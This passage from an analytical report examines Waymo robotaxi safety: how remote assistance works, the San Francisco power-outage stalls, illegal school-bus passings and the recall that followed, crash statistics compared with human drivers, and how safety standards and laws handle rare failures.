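The third option is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes how Waymo's remote agents answer questions sent by the car. The car still does the driving during these ordinary requests, although Waymo also has staff who can take manual control of a stuck car. Koopman says the company has handled novel situations by handing control to a remote operator, which is too strong a description of the ordinary requests.

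Remote help can be slow even for a few cars. When police activity in Las Vegas trapped some robotaxis from Zoox, another operator, remote staff took about ten minutes to help get them out, a Zoox manager said in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go (Waymo, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller.

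The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars coped. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. At 5.46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was preventing a fire engine from reaching an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service about ten minutes later.

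In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per car. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car went on by itself. News reports often give the number of stops as the number of cars, saying that nearly 1,600 Waymos froze for at least two minutes. SFCTA's count of more than 1,500 stalled cars also seems to be a count of stops.

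In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals. It also reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

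### Why there were too few people to ask

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A small staff can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,400 cars each request help once every two hours, and each request takes an assistant one minute to answer. The fleet then makes 20 requests a minute, enough to keep about 20 assistants busy. If the cars need help independently of one another, the number of busy assistants will typically vary by about √20, or four to five, so a staff of 70 will almost never run out.

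During a power cut, many cars need help at the same time. Suppose 800 cars each request help after every five minutes of driving, and the other 50 agents are free to respond, taking one minute per request. Each car then gets an answer only once every 16 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes, waits for ten and spends one with an agent. At any moment, about 550 cars are stopped, and some of them are blocking others.

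In this example, hiring another 70 agents would cut the wait to less than a minute. But they would have little to do on most other days, and a citywide power cut could still overwhelm the larger team.

Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. Its filing describes an alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and a way for the company to mark a region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote assistance at a dark light (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Allison Drutchas, a Waymo lawyer, told a federal safety forum that the usual check with remote assistance had been counterproductive and that a car should sometimes "trust its opinion and proceed" without an answer.

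This is a sensible fix for dark traffic lights, because the cars had driven through more than 7,000 of them that day. But it removes a second check that Waymo had once thought necessary. A car that treats every dark junction as a four-way stop still has to notice an officer directing traffic there, as police were doing at some junctions that evening. Waymo's recall eleven months later showed that its cars could fail to stay stopped for an officer.

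The fix also depends on communication. The power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, but an earthquake could cut communication, so that cars couldn't send requests and the company couldn't tell them they didn't need to. Other problems that affect many cars at once need their own fixes. On the Fourth of July, six months after the power cut, crowds and flat batteries left part of the fleet stuck again.

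### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a situation its cars already recognised. Drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, and stay stopped until it has finished loading. Waymo's cars are also supposed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. According to the recall report Waymo later filed with NHTSA, some cars that had stopped for a bus then calculated that they were holding it up, and drove on to get out of its way.

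A novelty detector would probably not have helped, because a school bus is a familiar sight. The software wrongly predicted what the bus was about to do, then gave a courtesy priority over the law. Waymo's first 100 million driverless miles had shown no sign of the problem because the cars had driven them with earlier software. Before the cause was widely understood, Koopman warned that a new failure of this kind would undermine safety claims based on past mileage.

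On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and concludes that similar incidents had probably happened before.

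Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

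The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were being picked up and dropped off. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service, saying its software fixes were sufficient. The company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

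A temporary limit would have suited this problem unusually well, because school buses run at known times. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman adds that Waymo could have used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses, or put safety drivers in its cars. He suggests a penalty-point system, like the one for human drivers, that would force a company to suspend operations or accept a narrower operating domain after repeated violations.

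### The wrong answer from Michigan

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin met a school bus that was picking up students on the opposite side of the road. According to the preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it, and three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

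The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and another vehicle followed it. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Here the car had detected its own uncertainty, stopped in a reasonable place and sent the right question to a human agent, who answered incorrectly. The November correction had stopped cars from putting a bus's progress above its stop signals, but it couldn't have prevented this mistake if the car was relying on the agent to determine whether the signals were active.

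On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the school bus incidents that came after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

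NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after the fix, which shows that the problem continued, but not that it was as frequent as before. Only eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the repair, and much more time has passed since. If, for example, there were 10 incidents in those eight weeks and 15 in the next 30 weeks of school, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 60%. If agents' wrong answers caused many of the later incidents, Waymo may have repaired the original fault and still have a problem with school buses.

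The cars are also hard to compare with human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school buses is perhaps ten times worse than theirs. But School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal passings a year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is about 12 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would commit about 24 violations a week. The known Waymo cases fall well short of this, though many others may have gone unrecorded. Most of the known cases come from Austin, where the buses have enforcement cameras.

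### Does human help replace machine reasoning?

Human help can replace a car's reasoning when one car has stopped out of the way and a person has time to look. If a delivery lorry is blocking a street, a human agent can tell the car to turn round, and the car doesn't need to understand what the lorry's driver is doing. But the car still has to detect that it needs help, which was Koopman's objection, and ask about the part of the situation that matters.

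How the car uses the agent's answer also matters. Suppose that, at a stopped school bus, the car's software and the agent are each wrong to choose "go" 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the car moves only when both choose "go", it will wrongly move 0.01% of the time. If the agent's answer overrides the software, the car will wrongly move 1% of the time, however good the software is. On 12 January, one "No" from the agent was apparently enough to make the car move.

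Requiring both to agree would be a good rule at a school bus, where an unnecessary wait usually lasts about a minute. During a power cut, the same rule would leave hundreds of cars waiting at dark junctions, so Waymo now lets its cars go through them without an answer. Developers can specify which rule applies in situations they have thought of. In any other situation, the car has to judge whether waiting or moving is more dangerous, so it still has to do some of the reasoning that remote assistance was meant to replace.

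Smith raises the reverse case, in which the car rejects the agent's advice. A car that always obeys will follow wrong answers like the one from Michigan, but a car that can refuse may stay stuck when the agent is right.

Outsiders can't tell how much self-driving cars rely on remote staff. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to disclose it, School Bus Fleet reports. A count of help requests alone would miss cases where a car should have requested help but didn't because its software was overconfident. The companies would also have to publish how often that happens and how often a remote agent's answer changed what the car was going to do.

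## Can a car be safe enough without covering every rare case?

A car that fails in some strange situations could still injure far fewer people than human drivers, because most crashes happen in ordinary situations, when people run red lights, misjudge turns or look at their phones. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, 95 in ordinary situations and 5 in strange ones. A car that avoids 95% of the ordinary crashes but has five times as many of the strange ones would have about 30 crashes over the same distance, 70% fewer than human drivers.

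### Waymo's crash record

In August 2026, a Waymo executive cited a 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes. The figure comes from Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which covers more than 220 million driverless miles through March. In September, Waymo raised the figure to 95% after adding miles through June.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
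|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the rates and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human rates.

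The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which one of its cars was hit or hit something, regardless of fault. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

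Nearly half of the improvement comes from junctions, which are a routine part of driving. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had about 404. That difference accounts for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided.

The record also limits how badly the cars could be doing in strange situations. If such situations caused 5% of human drivers' serious crashes, people would have had about three serious crashes in them over this distance. Waymo had three serious crashes in total, so even if all three happened in strange situations, its cars did no worse than people there. But nobody knows the real percentage, and Waymo's cars handle some strange situations by avoiding them or asking for help.

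The comparison covers five metropolitan areas with little snow and can't adjust for the time of day. It also excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered construction zones. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could beat that average and still be worse than a careful driver. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

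### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has checked Waymo's earlier record. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports on 977 incidents between 2021 and 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even scrapes that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident.

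Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that passed this test, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The check isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the descriptions of its own crashes.

For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS analysis by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of the difference. Most of it probably arises because IIHS used the whole urbanized area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its human rate but would be 47% below the IIHS rate. Waymo's weighting seems fairer for a city taxi, and its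 0.67 includes minor injuries that IIHS would have left out, but the estimated benefit in San Francisco depends heavily on which human rate is used.

Empty cars also make the injury record look better, since nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had no one on board. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. That is a good argument against the idea that empty cars explain most of the drop in injury crashes.

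### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over roughly 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

If Waymo's true fatal crash rate were the same as human drivers', it would have a 1.7% chance of being in at most one fatal crash and a 6% chance of being in at most two. So one fatal crash would be fairly good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, but two would fall just short of the usual 95% standard. Waymo had been in at least one by June 2026. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

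A count of this kind is little evidence of who caused the deaths. In Dallas in August 2026, a Waymo travelling at 24 mph detected a man stepping into the road about 150 feet ahead and began to slow. An SUV coming the other way hit him and threw him into the Waymo's lane, where he struck the side of the car, which had slowed to about 5 mph. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that police blamed nobody. The crash will still count as a fatal crash for Waymo if the company adds Dallas to its figures.

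### A child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign outside the school. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road in front of it, hidden by a large SUV. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

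*Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (Santa Monica Next, 2026) reports that Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the child. Waymo also cited a model in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

If a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it has to start braking about 0.3 seconds sooner to hit her at 6 mph instead of 14 mph. A computer could plausibly react that much faster than a person, but the model assumes that the person was also driving at 17 mph. On the same assumptions, a human driver who had slowed to 10 mph on seeing a queue of cars outside a school would have stopped before reaching her. The Waymo itself would probably have stopped just short of her at 15 mph, the speed limit on the stretch of road it had left 40 feet earlier.

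So a human driver would probably have done worse once the girl appeared, though a cautious one might have done better before then. The NTSB has not taken a position. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

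A child running out from between cars is a familiar danger, and a developer could reduce it with a rule that makes the car slow down near schools at certain hours. A driver who understands why cars are queuing outside a school would slow down without the rule, and would also do so outside a children's party.

### Failures that repeat

A car can get a situation wrong every time and still have an acceptable average time between failures, if that situation is rare enough. For example, it might always fail to recognise a motorcyclist lying in the road. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that such a car is unsafe, because it will hit the next fallen rider too.

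Suppose a car meets a fallen rider once in 10 million miles and hits the rider every time. One owner would probably never drive far enough to discover the problem. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would hit a rider every two weeks. That mileage is realistic, since Waymo was already driving more than 4 million miles a week in early 2026.

Whether the average would reveal the problem depends on which average one uses. The failure would add 0.1 crashes per million miles:

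| Outcome | Waymo's rate per million miles | Rate with the failure added | Change in the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 0.77 | 82% to 80% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.11 | 95% to 48% |

The figure for serious injuries would fall sharply, though the figure for all injuries would hardly change. Waymo's cars would have met about 27 fallen riders in 271.3 million miles, but they had only three serious crashes in total. The record is therefore good evidence against any failure that always causes serious injury and whose conditions recur more often than about once in 30 million miles. It can't rule out rarer failures, failures that seldom hurt anyone, such as passing a stopped school bus, or failures introduced by a recent software update.

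Even with the fallen-rider failure, the fleet would be safer than human drivers. At 5 million miles a week, people would have about one serious crash a week and the fleet about one every two weeks. Someone who cares only about the number of people hurt should prefer the fleet to no fleet. Waymo cites RAND research that found deploying cars slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

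But a company that cannot yet fix the failure need not abandon the service. After the second or third case, it would know what was happening and could keep its cars off the roads where it happened until it had a repair. If it changed nothing, motorcyclists would bear the harm while everyone else became safer. A known, repeated failure is also easier to fix than a human weakness such as looking at a phone while driving, because one software update reaches every car. The fleet's average safety is a good reason to let it operate, but the company should still deal with a failure like this.

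### Harm without a crash

Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. The figures won't include a cyclist hit by a driver swerving round a stalled Waymo, or a patient harmed because a Waymo delayed an ambulance. Maxwell describes a lawsuit by a cyclist who says she suffered brain and spinal injuries when she collided with Waymos blocking a bike lane. That case could count as an injury crash because it involved contact, but many of the close calls that residents have reported to San Francisco would not.

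It is hard to tell how much these harms matter overall. Waymo told CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its rides. If one in every 100 emergency responses that robotaxis block led to a death or serious injury, it would take about 5,500 blocked responses to cancel out the 55 serious crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided. There are far fewer known cases than that, so the crash benefit is probably much larger. But there is no national count of blocked responses, and an Arizona bill that would have required companies to report near misses failed to advance.

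One power cut or earthquake could also block many emergency crews in a single evening, a risk that an average over ordinary days would not show.

### What safety standards ask about the unknown

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with cars that cause harm although no part has broken. It sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous:

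| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: following a lane in daylight | Area 2: a flooded fast road, after Waymo's recall |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a disco ball that the car would avoid anyway | Area 3: a stopped school bus, before anyone noticed the fault |

The developer has to shrink areas 2 and 3. It can move a situation from area 2 to area 1 by improving the car, or remove it by narrowing the operational design domain. To shrink area 3, it has to look for hazardous situations through road driving, varied simulations and analysis of what could go wrong. Each discovery moves a situation from area 3 to area 2, where engineers can work on it.

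The standard allows some scenarios to remain in area 3, but the developer must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. That again requires estimating what nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate could help, although it counts harmless events too.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Koopman was its principal author. A developer might claim that its car is safe around school buses because it recognises them, stops, and stays stopped. It would need evidence for each of those parts, such as track tests and road data. The developer must also choose measurements that would show the claim to be false, and keep checking them once the cars are in service. One illegal pass would count against this claim even if nobody was hurt, so a safety case can reveal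 a repeated failure that doesn't show up in injury figures.

Waymo also uses a safety case. It says that it decides whether each new version is "safe enough" before release, and that its crash statistics are meant to measure the benefit afterward, not to settle that question. But a safety case depends on a complete list of claims, and a developer can leave out a situation it hasn't thought of.

### What the law requires

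Both standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract adopts them. The laws differ mainly in who has to be convinced, and when:

- **United Nations.** Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping on motorways. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft for automated driving in general, built around a safety case and monitoring in service, and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June.
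- **European Union.** Regulation 2022/1426 requires approval before sale, and the manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. It suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one per 250 million miles.
- **United Kingdom.** Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.
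- **United States.** No federal agency tests a car's driving before it goes into service. Companies certify that their vehicles meet standards for things like brakes and airbags, and NHTSA can demand a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. States add their own rules. California issues permits, and it recently allowed police to cite the companies for traffic violations.

Under the American recall system, a repeated failure counts as a problem even if the car is safe on average. Waymo had to recall its cars over how they handled floods, school buses and construction zones, while reporting more than 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. NHTSA's administrator called the cars' trouble with emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", a term from the safety standard ISO 21448.

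None of these laws or standards requires general reasoning. A developer can meet them with rules, targeted data, a narrow operating domain or remote staff, as long as it can show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Matching a careful human driver could still require something close to reasoning, depending on how regulators define that driver. The guidance for Regulation 157 describes one who starts braking 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger. A computer can react faster than that without understanding anything about people. But a careful driver outside the school in Santa Monica would have been going slowly before any hazard appeared, and a test of reaction times alone would not show whether a car does the same.
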